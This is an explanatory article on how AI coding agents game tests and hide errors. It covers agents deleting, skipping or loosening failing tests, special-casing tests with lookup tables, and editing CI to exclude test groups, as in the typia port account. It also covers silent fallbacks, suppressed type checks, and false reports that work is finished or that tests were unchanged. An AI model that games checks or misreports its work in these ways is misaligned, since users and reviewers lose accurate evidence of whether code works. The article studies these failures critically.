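A maintainer who knows the project can notice problems that its tests don't cover. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three widely used Python projects, reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests that tried to solve tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The pull requests came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and the main analysis covered those that had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each pull request.

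The reviewers would have rejected roughly half of the passing patches, even after adjusting for disagreement among them. For that adjustment, they also judged 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. A model whose patches they accepted 34% of the time would therefore get an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, the figure Ebrahimi and colleagues cite.

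Not all of the rejected code was wrong. The maintainers gave one of three main reasons: the patch didn't properly fix the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two are functional failures. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more of its patches that passed without properly fixing the problem. Claude Opus 4 had more patches whose only fault was quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved on quality.

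The review doesn't establish that gaming is why Claude 3.7 Sonnet's incorrect patches passed their tests, although Anthropic has acknowledged special-casing by that model. It recorded what was wrong with the patches, not how the models arrived at them, and a partial fix that passed a weak test would look the same as gaming.

Each model had one attempt, while a human contributor would normally revise the work after feedback. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections, so the review doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Unlike in ordinary review, the maintainers couldn't run CI, the problems were old, and the maintainers had instructions to overlook missing tests, which made things easier for the models. The review covers three projects, one benchmark and one harness, and its newest model is now about a year old.

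For current models, the closest comparison is *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. The first version, which Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) presented in *Introducing FrontierCode*, was designed to measure whether a maintainer would merge the agent's work. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks and grading criteria based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. A solution that fails any *blocking* criterion scores zero, and other solutions receive a weighted score.

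When the new version came out in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%, Grok 4.7 with 28.6% and Gemini 4 Argon with 26.3%. These are average scores, so 45.5% doesn't mean maintainers would merge 45.5% of the work. Comparing them with the results of the maintainers' review wouldn't measure progress either, because the tasks and the grading are different.

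A low score doesn't necessarily mean that the code is wrong, either. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the previous version, in which graders looked at whether the code worked and whether it broke anything else, but also at its style and whether it followed the project's conventions. The overall score combines all of these. Cognition says that the new version puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that an agent should be able to work out for itself. For example, a prompt may describe a bug in one part of the code when the same bug is also in a neighbouring part. An agent that fixes only the first has done what the prompt literally asked, but users will still run into the bug.

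Human contributors miss such things too. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the pull request the project originally merged, and Cognition's audits often found edge cases that the original contributors had overlooked. One was a security vulnerability, which Cognition reported to the project's maintainers.

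## Deleted, skipped and weakened tests

An agent that can edit the test files can also pass by changing the tests instead of the program. Suppose the booking site has 200 tests and 188 of them pass, a rate of 94%. If the agent deletes the 12 that fail, the pass rate rises to 100%, although the program has not changed.

### How an edit turns a failing suite green

CI typically shows a green mark when the tests pass, and each of the seven edits in the table would produce one here. In the last row, the agent stops running a whole group of 50 tests, including the 12 that fail.

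| Edit | Test summary afterwards | What the project loses |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the failing tests | 188 passed | The checks, and the record that anyone wanted them |
| Mark them as skipped | 188 passed, 12 skipped | The checks, until someone removes the marks |
| Mark them as expected to fail | 188 passed, 12 expected failures | The alarm, though the tests still run |
| Loosen an assertion or a tolerance | 200 passed | The ability to tell the right answer from some wrong ones |
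| Replace the tested component with a stand-in | 200 passed | All evidence about the real component |
| Regenerate the stored expected output | 200 passed | The record of what correct output looked like |
| Run only a subset | 150 passed | The 12 failing checks and 38 working ones |

Someone who remembers that the project had 200 tests could notice four of these edits from the summary. The other three leave the total unchanged. Take a test that an eight-night stay at a rate of 100 costs 720 after the discount, when the faulty function returns 800:

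```python
# Original test, which fails
assert stay_price(8, 100) == 720

# Loosened to accept the wrong price as well
assert stay_price(8, 100) in (720, 800)

# Loosened with a tolerance, so anything from 620 to 820 passes
assert abs(stay_price(8, 100) - 720) <= 100

# Replaced with a stand-in, so the real function never runs
stay_price = lambda nights, nightly_rate: 720
assert stay_price(8, 100) == 720
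```

Some assertions can't fail. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, gives an example from a task based on scikit-learn. The test should have checked that every value was at most 1 *and* at least 0. Instead it used *or*, a mistake a person could also easily make, so the condition was true of any number.

Stand-ins, which programmers call *mocks*, are often legitimate. For example, a test of the booking page shouldn't charge a real credit card. But a mock returns whatever its author programmed it to return, so the test provides no evidence that the real payment service behaves that way. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that, among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the rest. The difference was smaller within the same repositories (36% against 28%).

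Regenerating expected output is also routine. Many projects store a correct result, such as the full text of a confirmation email, and compare new output with it. When someone redesigns the email, a single command replaces the stored copy. If the agent runs that command while the price in the email is wrong, the wrong price becomes the standard, and the test will fail when somebody later corrects the price. Agents can make a similar mistake in new tests. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), which includes suites that agents translated from C++ to Rust, found signs that the agent had kept faulty expected results in 11.1% of runs. A suite with such results could pass while preserving an error in the program.

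### The typia port

The most detailed account of these edits is Jeongho Nam's *AI Deleted My Tests and Said 'All Tests Pass'*, in which the agents didn't always touch the test files. Nam describes four overnight attempts to port typia, a library that turns TypeScript type definitions into code for checking data. The TypeScript compiler was moving to the Go language, so typia had to move too. Nam asked for a mechanical translation that kept the files, names and algorithms as they were, and told the agent to keep working until the tests passed. The test suite had about 2,900 files and 80,000 lines.

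After the first night, CI passed, but about two thirds of typia's core logic was missing. The agent had also deleted every failing test, shrinking the test tree by 70%. The work report stated that all tests passed, which was true of the remaining tests, but didn't mention the deletions.

Nam then added a rule against modifying, deleting or simplifying tests. On the second attempt, the agent didn't change the tests but special-cased them. It ran the original typia on the 168 data structures in the suite and stored the resulting code in lookup tables, much as Codex had done with its C compiler. When Nam added one new structure, every test that used the lookup table for that structure failed.

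For the third attempt, Nam also banned lookup tables. The agent rebuilt typia on top of Zod, an existing library that can't handle some of the types typia was designed for. It then edited the CI workflow file to exclude five groups of tests, including those for recursive types, but left the test files in the repository.

The fourth attempt succeeded. Nam had switched to Codex with GPT-5.5 and also translated one 270-line file by hand as an example, so it isn't clear which change helped. Nam deliberately doesn't name the models used in the three failed attempts.

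Nam read the changes each morning, so the account is good evidence of what the agents did, but weaker evidence of why. Nam concludes that an agent whose only signal is a passing test suite will always look for a way to appear to pass. Three runs of one job can't establish that, and Nam reports that an earlier project with a similar set-up had always worked.

### Other developers' accounts

Jesse's blog post *That time it tried to delete all my tests* (30 April 2026) describes a problem with Claude Code from the previous autumn. The agent removed one assertion from a test file. The next day it deleted a whole test file from an active project. The day after that, Jesse stopped it just before it ran a command to delete everything with "test" in its name.

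Jesse asked five fresh sessions why the agent was deleting tests. Four pointed to Jesse's own standing instructions, which made the agent responsible for all tests and described a single failure as close to the failure of the project. Deleting the tests meant that none could fail. Jesse added a line to the instructions stating that reduced test coverage is worse than a failing test, and the deletions stopped.

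The sessions' agreement is weak evidence, because they all ran the same tool with the same instructions, and their answers were guesses about work done in other sessions. The change after the new line was added is stronger evidence, though it comes from one user and has no comparison. If the explanation is right, the instructions created the same incentive as a training task that rewards only passing the tests.

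A developer of blockchain security tools described a milder case in a reply to Nam. The developer had wrongly assumed that an outside service existed, and the agent wrote a mock of it that repeated the mistake. All 87 tests passed, but three features failed on real data. Nobody had weakened a test, and the agent had no failing tests to work around.

In *Augmented Coding*, Kent Beck, a programmer known for promoting writing tests before code, treats disabled or deleted tests as a warning sign that the agent is cheating. His other warning signs are repeated loops and features nobody requested. He watched the agent's intermediate results so that he could step in.

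An agent can also rely too heavily on a bad test. A user of the code editor Cursor describes this in a forum thread, *Agent/Model issues understanding the proper...precedence with unit test fixes*. The user had reviewed a web service's access-control code and was satisfied with it, but its tests had never run with the rest of the suite. When they ran and failed, the agent changed the access-control code and explained that it had done so because of how the tests' mocks were designed. According to the user, the test cases were sound and only the mocks needed fixing.

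This is arguably worse than a weakened test, since the agent has changed working access-control code and the tests now pass. But it isn't clearly test gaming. An agent that treats the tests as the specification would do the same without trying to game them, and in most projects a failing test means the code is wrong. The user saw this often and suggested that agents check the mocks for faults first.

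Training could encourage test edits only if those edits earned a reward. *FrogNano* singles out changes to test files that the grader does not replace before scoring. These changes can hide that the agent broke something that used to work. A user's repository usually has no grader to restore the tests, so every such edit takes effect there. ImpossibleBench, covered in a later section, measures how often agents cheat when no honest solution can pass.

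### What pull requests show

Like the Reddit posts, these accounts can't show how common the edits are. Pull requests give a broader picture, and agents mostly add tests in them. *Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests* (Milanese, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) compared 6,582 pull requests that agents helped write with 3,122 written mainly by people, then took a sample of 633 that included tests and sorted them by how the tests had changed.

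| | Agent-supported | Human |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests: include test changes | 42.9% | 40.0% |
| Sample: add tests alongside a code change | 68.4% | 54.8% |
| Sample: modify tests alongside a code change | 20.6% | 43.5% |
| Sample: delete tests alongside a code change | 0.9% | 4.8% |

The deletion figures are based on three agent-supported pull requests and 14 human ones. Among pull requests that changed only tests, agent-supported and human ones did not differ significantly on any of the three measures.

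The near-equal rates in the first row may partly reflect which projects use agents. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, covers 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java repositories. Across all the repositories, agent-supported and human pull requests changed tests about equally often (60.1% and 59.4%). But agents did more of their work in repositories where tests were changed less often. For changes of the same size in a typical repository, 55.0% of agent-supported pull requests changed tests, compared with 45.8% of human ones.

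The larger study also found that agent-supported and human pull requests change tests differently. The odds that an agent-supported pull request added tests were about 1.5 times those of a human one. The odds that it deleted tests were between 0.51 and 0.77 times those of a human one, depending on what else changed. Agent-supported pull requests that modified tests added assertions more often than human ones did. These findings don't suggest that agents routinely remove tests from the code that projects accept.

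The tests that agents add may check little of their new code. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) studied 4,882 pull requests by agents and found that 49.6% of those that changed program code also changed tests. For some of the merged pull requests, they ran the project's test suite with and without the agent's test changes and counted how many of the agent's new lines were executed. The agent's test changes raised that number in only 23 of 64 Java pull requests (35.9%) and 136 of 605 Python pull requests (22.5%).

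Some of the others had no room to improve because existing tests already executed every new line. Among the remaining Java pull requests, agents deleted 82 tests and added 31. These counts don't necessarily contradict the low rate of deletion in the larger study, which measured something different. Dipongkor and colleagues counted individual tests in fewer than 41 pull requests, so one or two large clean-ups could account for most of the 82. They also didn't compare agents with people, and their figures don't show whether a deleted test still served a purpose. The usual problem in Python was that agents added tests that ran other code, which happened in about three quarters of the pull requests without a gain.

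### Why merged changes hide what happened in the session

Merged pull requests can't show how often agents attempt to weaken tests. The larger study by Milanese and colleagues compares the repository just before and just after a merge. If an agent deletes a test and the developer restores it before the merge, the two versions match. Work that the developer throws away never enters the data. The study also measures changes to Java code, so excluding a group of tests in the CI workflow file, as in Nam's third attempt, wouldn't count as a change to tests. Records of whole sessions, such as the ones Transluce judged, capture more of these attempts.

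A merge doesn't prove that anyone read the tests, either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes by agents meant to make software faster. In 306 cases, the person who had run the agent also merged the change. Of those merges, 209 happened within an hour, and 97% of these quick merges had no written comment from a person. A loosened assertion could go unnoticed in such a merge, and a study like those above would record it as an ordinary modification.

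### When a test should change

A test should change when the behaviour it expects is no longer what the user wants. If the hotel raises its discount from 10% to 15%, the test that expects 630 for seven nights must be changed to expect 595. A test can also be wrong from the start. When a project removes a feature, it should also remove that feature's tests. Milanese and colleagues cite a 2012 study of six Java programs in which developers deleted failing tests more often than they repaired them, usually because the code under test no longer existed. The higher rate of deletion among people may therefore reflect ordinary maintenance. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that agents tend to keep old code, which would also give them fewer reasons to delete its tests.

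Leaving a test alone can also be a mistake. In one case from *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026), a change to a program altered the web page code it produced. All three agent set-ups shown correctly updated three failing tests, but none updated a fourth, which still passed although it was out of date. A trace of one agent, Codex CLI, showed that it found tests to update by running them and seeing which failed. It stopped once every test passed and the tests executed enough of the code, so nothing prompted it to check a stale test that passed.

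A reader can judge a changed test by asking where its new expected value came from. The value of 595 comes from the hotel's request, because 15% off 700 is 595. A new value of 800 for eight nights matches only what the faulty program returns. A reader can also ask why a test was skipped, and a good answer would name a specific reason, such as a missing database or a known bug.

It also helps to run the new tests on the old code, where a test written to catch a bug should fail. *Merged, Not Measured* re-ran 23 performance changes that projects had rejected. In several cases, the agent's new tests passed on the old code as well, so they didn't test for the problem. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of coding work that includes writing tests, breaks the code on purpose to see whether the tests fail. In one task, it replaced an email-processing function with a line that returns zero. GPT-5.4 had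 tested the function on messages that had already been processed, where zero is the right answer, so its test still passed.

The current version of a test may not show whether someone has weakened it. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) staged a case where an engineer's commit had loosened a check to accept either 576 or 784, when only 576 was correct. Claude Opus 5.5 had to report on the tests before a release to 40,000 students. It read the test file and noticed the loosened check, but told the release owner that the tests had not changed. The commit log, which records every edit, would have shown the change. Human reviewers should look at changes to test files, stored outputs and CI settings, and compare how many tests ran before and after those changes.

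Some forbidden edits don't weaken any tests. *The Verification Horizon* classes changes to tests, skips and expected outputs as tampering. In one of its examples, an agent added its own file to the tests of Django, a toolkit for building websites, while acknowledging a restriction on modifying tests. This broke a rule but left the existing checks in place. Jesse considers blocking all edits to test files counterproductive at best, since agents also need to update them. A later section covers protections that try to allow such updates.

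## Errors hidden by fallbacks, placeholder data and suppressed checks

An agent can also hide errors without changing any tests. It can write code that replaces a failed result with a normal-looking one while the program runs, or turn off the tools that check the code for mistakes before the program runs.

### How a failed lookup becomes a wrong invoice

When an operation fails, most programming languages raise an *exception*, a signal that stops the program unless some code catches it. Code *swallows* an exception when it catches it and does nothing. A *silent fallback* also substitutes a default, an old value or invented data, without reporting the failure.

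Suppose the booking site prices its rooms in euros and now wants to accept dollars. An agent writes code that gets the day's rate from an outside service:

```python
def payment_rate(currency):
    try:
        return rate_service.fetch(currency)
    except Exception:
        return 1.0

def invoice_total(price_in_euros, currency):
    return price_in_euros * payment_rate(currency)

assert invoice_total(700, "EUR") == 700
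assert invoice_total(700, "USD") > 0
```

The second test only checks that the total is positive, because the dollar rate changes daily. The CI machine has no internet access, so the lookup fails and the fallback sets the rate to 1.0. Both totals are then 700, and both tests pass. Without the fallback, both tests would fail and someone would have to find out why.

The code works on the live site until the site's access key for the rate service expires. From then on, guests pay one dollar for each euro. If a euro is worth 1.15 dollars, a 700-euro stay should cost 805 dollars, but the invoice is for 700 dollars and looks normal. At 20 such invoices a day, the site has lost 44,100 dollars by the time an accountant notices three weeks later.

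If the function had let the exception through, the first dollar payment after the key expired would have failed with an error message about the key. The site would have lost a few bookings, and a developer could have fixed the problem that day. A crash is often safer because the damage is visible immediately, while a wrong number spreads into invoices, refunds and tax returns that people later have to correct one by one.

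The line `except Exception` also catches mistakes in the code itself. If the agent had misspelled `fetch`, the lookup would never have worked, but the tests would still have passed. *Beware LLMs' pathological guardrailing*, a forum post, makes the same point about a function that returns 0 when a database query fails. The rest of the program can't tell whether 0 is an item's stored price or the result of a lost connection, and a wrong table name in the query might go unnoticed until it affects customers.

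Whether the fallback is test gaming depends on how it got there. An agent that adds it after seeing the tests fail in CI has made them pass without getting a rate, but an agent could also have written the same code from the start with no test in mind.

### False success and placeholder data

Code can also hide a failure by returning a success message. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) gives the example of a function that returns the status "ok" even when it fails to save data. It writes the failure to a log, but the user may close the page believing that the data is safe.

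Code that swallows errors is particularly harmful when it is supposed to look for them. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes two such faults in a live system that runs AI agents. A summary counted the checks that had failed but not those that had crashed, so it showed no problems while some checks weren't working. Another program looked for the code of 67 checks in the wrong field of a settings file, so for months it ran none of them and recorded a pass each time. This fault came to light only when a new check passed despite a deliberate attempt to make it fail. A person or a model could easily make either mistake.

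Placeholder data is normal in a prototype, where a designer may need ten invented guests to lay out a page. It becomes a hidden error when the feature looks finished and nothing marks the data as invented. DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, found cases of this when it built more than 15 applications with five coding tools in 2025. In one journal app, a button was supposed to summarise the day's entry using an outside AI service. The agent had put in a placeholder access key instead of asking for a real one, so the request failed and the user got a fixed text beginning "Today was a good day". In another failure of the same feature, the app left "Generating…" on the screen and wrote the error to the browser's developer console, which most users never open.

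DAPLab concludes that the tools repeatedly favor code that runs over code that is correct. It documented hundreds of failures of all kinds, but it doesn't say how many involved hidden errors, and it had no human-built applications for comparison.

### When a fallback is good design

Some programs should keep going after a failure. If the service that supplies hotel photos is down, a grey box is better than an error page. Even for the payment rate, the site's owner might accept yesterday's rate for a few hours:

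```python
def payment_rate(currency):
    try:
        rate = rate_service.fetch(currency)
    except ServiceUnavailable:
        saved = saved_rates.get(currency)
        if saved is None or saved.age_in_hours > 24:
            raise
        alert_staff("Using a saved rate", currency, saved.age_in_hours)
        return saved.rate
    saved_rates.store(currency, rate)
    return rate
```

This version catches only one named failure, so an expired key or a misspelled function name still causes a crash. When it catches that failure, it substitutes a real rate less than a day old. If there isn't one, `raise` lets the exception through. Staff get an alert each time, and the owner has agreed to the rule, so nobody has to discover the substitution from the accounts.

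A log entry alone gives much weaker protection, because the rest of the program still receives a number and uses it. The function in the forum post, for example, logs a warning but still returns 0. Agents face a similar problem when they use outside services. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested 15 public research services and found that 11 of them accepted at least one request containing a plausible mistake without reporting an error, e.g. by ignoring a misnamed filter. The agents' answers were wrong 70.1% of the time when they received a suspect value with a warning attached, but only 1.7% of the time when the harness withheld the value. The experiment tested agents' answers rather than the code they write, but it suggests that a warning is easy to disregard when a usable number comes with it.

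### Exception handling in AI-written code

The largest count comes from *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), in which Liu, Widyasari and colleagues ran automatic code checkers on public repositories before and after 302,600 changes that carried the mark of an AI coding tool. Overly broad exception handling was the most common problem the changes introduced, with 41,374 cases, or 14.9% of all the problems found in Python code. In one case, Claude Code wrote a few lines for ArchiveBox, a web archiving program, that loaded a data file and ignored any error (`except: pass`). A later change fixed this within hours.

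Not all of the 41,374 cases hide an error. The rule flags code that catches nearly every kind of exception, even if that code then reports the problem properly. Liu and colleagues also had no human-written changes for comparison, so their count doesn't show that AI tools do this more often than people do.

Parris did make that comparison. A rule-based scanner went through 955 files from agents' pull requests and 955 files by people, matched by programming language and size:

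| Check | AI files | Human files |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions swallowed or caught too broadly | 263 | 185 |
| Fallbacks scattered through the code | 33 | 35 |
| Degraded results presented as reliable | 43 | 45 |
| Empty results that could mean either "none" or "failed" | 30 | 32 |
| Background tasks that nobody supervises | 80 | 96 |

The AI files had 42% more exception-handling problems than the human files but did as well or slightly better on the other checks shown. The extra problems are therefore swallowed and broadly caught exceptions. The check for scattered fallbacks, which is the closest to the payment-rate example, found no difference.

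There are also reasons to be cautious about the excess. Parris built the scanner to find the problems that his theory predicts, and its severity ratings are rules of thumb. The comparison didn't match files by what the software does. Code that talks to outside services needs more exception handling than code that does arithmetic, so the excess might arise because agents worked on more code that talks to outside services. In a smaller pilot with 300 files in each group, AI and human Python files had almost the same rate of serious findings, while in the larger comparison the AI rate was more than twice as high.

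Tests are unlikely to catch such problems, because a test runs error-handling code only if it triggers an error. In the merged pull requests by agents that Dipongkor and colleagues studied, tests never ran 81.0% of the new error-handling lines in Python or 86.0% of those in Java, though the Java figure is based on only 43 lines. The Python tests also missed most other code, including 63.1% of new assignments, so error handling is only somewhat less tested than the rest.

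Asking another model to look for hidden errors may not be enough either. Parris gave a language model the same checks to apply to individual files. The scanner had reported 15 failed checks across two of the files, and the model marked all 15 as passed. Parris tested a single model, and nobody determined whether it or the scanner was right, so the result is only a reason to be careful.

### What tools can catch before the program runs

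A *linter* checks code, without running it, for suspicious patterns such as undefined names. Liu and colleagues describe a case in Firecrawl, a tool for collecting web pages, where the agent Devin wrote code that passed on a value called `cache` that didn't exist. The program would crash whenever it reached that line, and the maintainer took 42 days to fix it. A linter can find such a line in seconds. Compilers give similar warnings, for instance when a program may use a variable before giving it a value.

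A *type checker* makes sure that the program uses each value in a way that suits its kind. It will object if the code tries to multiply a guest's name by a price. TypeScript, a widely used language for websites, is essentially JavaScript with a type checker added. In this example, the booking site receives a reply that may or may not contain a total:

```typescript
type Quote = { total: number };
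type Reply = { total?: number };  // the "?" means the total may be missing

function priceLabel(quote: Quote) {
  return "Total: " + quote.total.toFixed(2);
}

// Before: the type checker rejects this line
priceLabel(reply);

// After, with the check suppressed in two different ways
// @ts-ignore
priceLabel(reply);
priceLabel(reply as any);

// After, with a silent fallback
priceLabel({ total: reply.total ?? 0 });

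// After, with the problem handled
if (reply.total === undefined) {
  throw new Error("The quote has no total");
}
priceLabel({ total: reply.total });
```

All four later versions pass the checker. The two that suppress the check crash in the guest's browser if the total is missing, which is what the checker had warned about. The fallback doesn't crash, but it offers the guest a room for 0.00, and a search for suppressed checks wouldn't find it. The last version also stops, but with an error message that describes the problem, which the site can use to show "price unavailable".

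### How checks get switched off

*Check suppression* means telling one of these tools to ignore a problem that the code still has. The common methods differ mainly in how much they switch off:

| Method | Example | What escapes the check |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore comment | `// @ts-ignore` in TypeScript, `# type: ignore` in Python | One line |
| Assertion | `reply as Quote`, or `!` for "this is never missing" | One claim about a value, which the checker takes on trust |
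| Catch-all type | `any` in TypeScript, `Any` in Python | Every use of the value, wherever the program passes it on as `any` |
| File-wide switch | `// @ts-nocheck` | The whole file |
| Relaxed configuration | Turning off TypeScript's `strict` setting | A group of checks across the project |

Suppressing a warning is sometimes correct, because checkers raise false alarms. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that decides whether a warning is genuine, then repairs the code if it is and suppresses the warning if it isn't. Even a justified suppression can still hide other problems. In the Java projects the agent works on, the comment `//NOSONAR` silences every warning on a line, including any that a later edit causes. The alternative, `@SuppressWarnings`, names a single rule but can cover a whole method or class.

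Type checkers also miss many bugs. *Do Developers Read Type Information?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which TypeScript and a similar tool, Flow, detected only 60 of 400 bugs. A clean type check is therefore weak evidence that a program works. But the low detection rate doesn't justify suppressing a message, because the message is about something the checker did detect.

Transluce's study found severe cases of weakened checks in about 2% of public sessions. Transluce also describes an agent that faced type errors in a project's test files. In its written reasoning, the agent considered whether to fix all the errors or suppress them by putting `@ts-nocheck` at the top of the files. It chose the second option to resolve the problem quickly, and wrote a loop that added the line to TypeScript files in two directories.

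This wouldn't necessarily change any test result, because many projects run their tests without checking types. But if a function later requires a currency as well as a price, the type checker would normally list every test that still calls it the old way. With the switch in place, it skips those files. The choice wasn't an oversight, because the agent had identified the proper repair in its reasoning. That doesn't show that training caused the choice, and a programmer in a hurry might well do the same.

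The evidence on ignore comments and file-wide switches consists of individual cases like this one, but one study directly compares agents' use of `any` and assertions with people's.

### `any` in pull requests by agents and people

*Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared 545 TypeScript pull requests by agents with 269 by people, all involving changes to types. The agents' pull requests added `any` 2.16 times on average, and the human ones 0.24 times. Agents also used more assertions that bypass the type checker.

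The ninefold difference probably overstates how differently agents write code. The study counted additions per pull request, not per line, so larger pull requests would have more of everything. Agents did use more of every advanced type feature in the study, including those that make code safer. The reported effect size implies a standard deviation of about 6, so a few pull requests with many `any`s probably account for much of the 2.16 average.

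The agents also differed from one another. GitHub Copilot removed more `any` types than it added, while Cursor added about 2.5 for each one it removed and OpenAI's Codex about 2.3. The data dates from October 2025 or earlier, so it describes older models.

Lee and colleagues also report that projects accepted 45.8% of the agents' pull requests and 25.3% of the human ones, and suggest that reviewers may let type problems through. But projects rejected 42.6% of the agents' pull requests and only 2.6% of the human ones, so most of the human ones were probably still undecided. Among decided pull requests, the acceptance rates would be about 52% for agents and 91% for people, which is not what one would expect if reviewers were accepting agents' code too easily.

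They conclude that agents prioritize successful compilation over sound types. The counts fit that conclusion, but they don't show why an agent used `any` in a particular case. The user's request also matters. If it asks only for a project to be converted to TypeScript so that it compiles, `any` is a quick way to do that. The sample request in OpenAI's *Prompting* guide rules out this shortcut by asking for an app that compiles in strict mode "without explicit `any` type definitions".

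### Three explanations for hidden errors

Many developers blame training. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) wrote in October that models were "mortally terrified of exceptions" and asked what AI labs were doing to them during reinforcement learning. One user replied that models even inject fake values so that a function can never fail. *Beware LLMs' pathological guardrailing* likewise argues that training teaches models to avoid crashes and failed tests because these are easy to detect. These claims are based on experienced users' impressions rather than measurements.

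A simple pass-or-fail reward scores a crash and a wrong answer the same. If a test requires a total of 805 dollars, an exception and a total of 700 both earn nothing. A fallback earns more reward than a crash only where the test is too weak to detect the wrong value, or where the crash would make more tests fail. For example, an exception while the program starts can fail every test at once, but a wrong default fails only the tests that check it.

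Some training schemes reward code for running even when its answer isn't fully correct. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) describes one that gives partial credit for valid syntax, for running without a crash and for producing output. This is meant to help a model that rarely solves the whole task, since a pass-or-fail reward would give nearly correct code the same score as code with a syntax error. As a side effect, code that returns a wrong default value can score higher than code that raises an exception. This is one published research scheme, and it doesn't show how companies train commercial models.

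Human ratings could create a similar pressure. Parris suggests that people give a program that finishes a higher rating than one that stops with an error, even if the finished result is wrong. He proposes testing this by comparing models before and after training on human feedback, but hasn't done so. His file comparison shows only that the AI files had more of the problem, so it doesn't establish whether human ratings are the cause.

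A second explanation is that models imitate human code. The 185 exception-handling problems in the human files show that models had plenty of examples to learn from. People also overuse catch-all types. *Toward a Corpus Study of the Dynamic Gradual Type* (2025) identified eight ways in which Python programmers use `Any`, including cases where a more precise type was available. Imitation easily explains why models write such code, but it explains less well why they would write more of it than people do, unless they learned disproportionately from tutorials, quick scripts and other code where hiding an error does little harm.

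Instructions can also lead a model to hide errors. Users ask for code that is robust or never crashes, and a model may take this to mean that every error needs a substitute value. Companies' own instructions can both encourage and forbid such substitutes. The prompt that OpenAI's *Model guidance* recommends for GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier coding model, tells it to fill in missing details with reasonable assumptions and complete a working version. The same prompt forbids broad exception handling, silent defaults, "success-shaped fallbacks" and unnecessary use of `as any`. These demands conflict when an access key is missing, because the agent can't make the feature work without either inventing something or asking. The prompt does allow the agent to stop and ask when it is truly blocked.

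Some evidence suggests that the wording of instructions has a large effect. In the experiment with silent service failures, telling agents that they could answer "cannot be determined" cut the share of wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%. At least in that setting, many of the errors came from agents behaving as though they had to produce a number. Training could have taught them to do this, so the result doesn't rule out the first explanation.

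For code, the evidence on how to word instructions is anecdotal. The forum post recommends telling agents to fail early and visibly, and never to produce invalid defaults. A reader replied that models often break such a rule while writing but identify the violation when they check, so it also helps to have the agent review its finished changes and replace placeholder values with descriptive errors.

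## False reports that work is finished

An agent's report on its work can also hide a problem. Suppose the agent that added dollar payments to the booking site reports, "Dollar payments now work. All tests pass." The tests pass, but the agent never received an exchange rate from the outside service, so it hasn't shown that dollar payments work. The report's first sentence is a *false completion claim*, a statement in a work report that something is done, fixed or verified when the agent's own records (its commands, their output and its edits) don't support it.

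### Why the report matters

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they rarely watched their agents work. Afterwards, many skimmed the agent's summary of its changes or treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One exception was a developer who read and approved every line because colleagues would make decisions that depended on knowing exactly how the code worked.

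Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at the same company as the interviewers, and they mostly gave agents small tasks, whose results are fairly easy to read. After a long unsupervised task, the agent's report may be the only account the user reads before accepting the work. It may also be the next agent's only source of information, since an agent that resumes a project in a new session depends on notes from the previous one.

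### Claims that agents took back

The most detailed study of false reports is *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, which Yang, He and colleagues published in November 2026. They started with 1,221 examples of inaccurate self-reporting that Tang and colleagues had found in developers' conversations with agents. They kept those in which the user challenged a claim about the work and the agent then admitted the claim was wrong or unsupported.

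This left 395 claims. A model may concede a point just to be agreeable, so Yang and colleagues also compared each claim with the agent's records. They couldn't settle 56 of them, and sorted the other 339 into four categories with eleven subtypes:

| Category | Share of claims | Subtypes (number of claims) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | Unfinished parts (110), conditions the code doesn't handle (71), a limited check taken as proof that a feature works (56) | An agent raised a search limit from 100 to 20,000, but the page still asked for 100 results |
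| Misreported observations | 13.3% | Check results (21), actions taken (13), quantities (11) | After adding four items to a list of six, an agent reported 14 |
| Faulty explanations | 12.4% | Causes (25), rules about how software behaves (17) | An agent blamed one audio component for silence without isolating it as the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | Wrong object (13), wrong version (12), wrong source (3) | An agent reported that a fix was in a pull request that had merged before the fix existed |

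The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims belong to more than one category.

In one case of overstated success, a user wanted an agent to update a pull request. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to a new branch in the main repository, and the pull request was linked to a branch in the contributor's own copy. The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried another branch name in the main repository, which changed nothing, and then found the right destination.

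In another case, an agent rebuilt a plugin that had been hanging when the program OpenCode started. The agent tested the plugin with a mock in place of OpenCode, and the plugin started in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin should now start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. Yang and colleagues suggest that an accurate report would have given the result of the limited test and said that startup in OpenCode still needed to be checked.

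In both cases the code passed real tests and the agent didn't game them, but the tests didn't check what the agent went on to claim. An agent can therefore do honest work and still make a false report, and the honest work makes the report more convincing.

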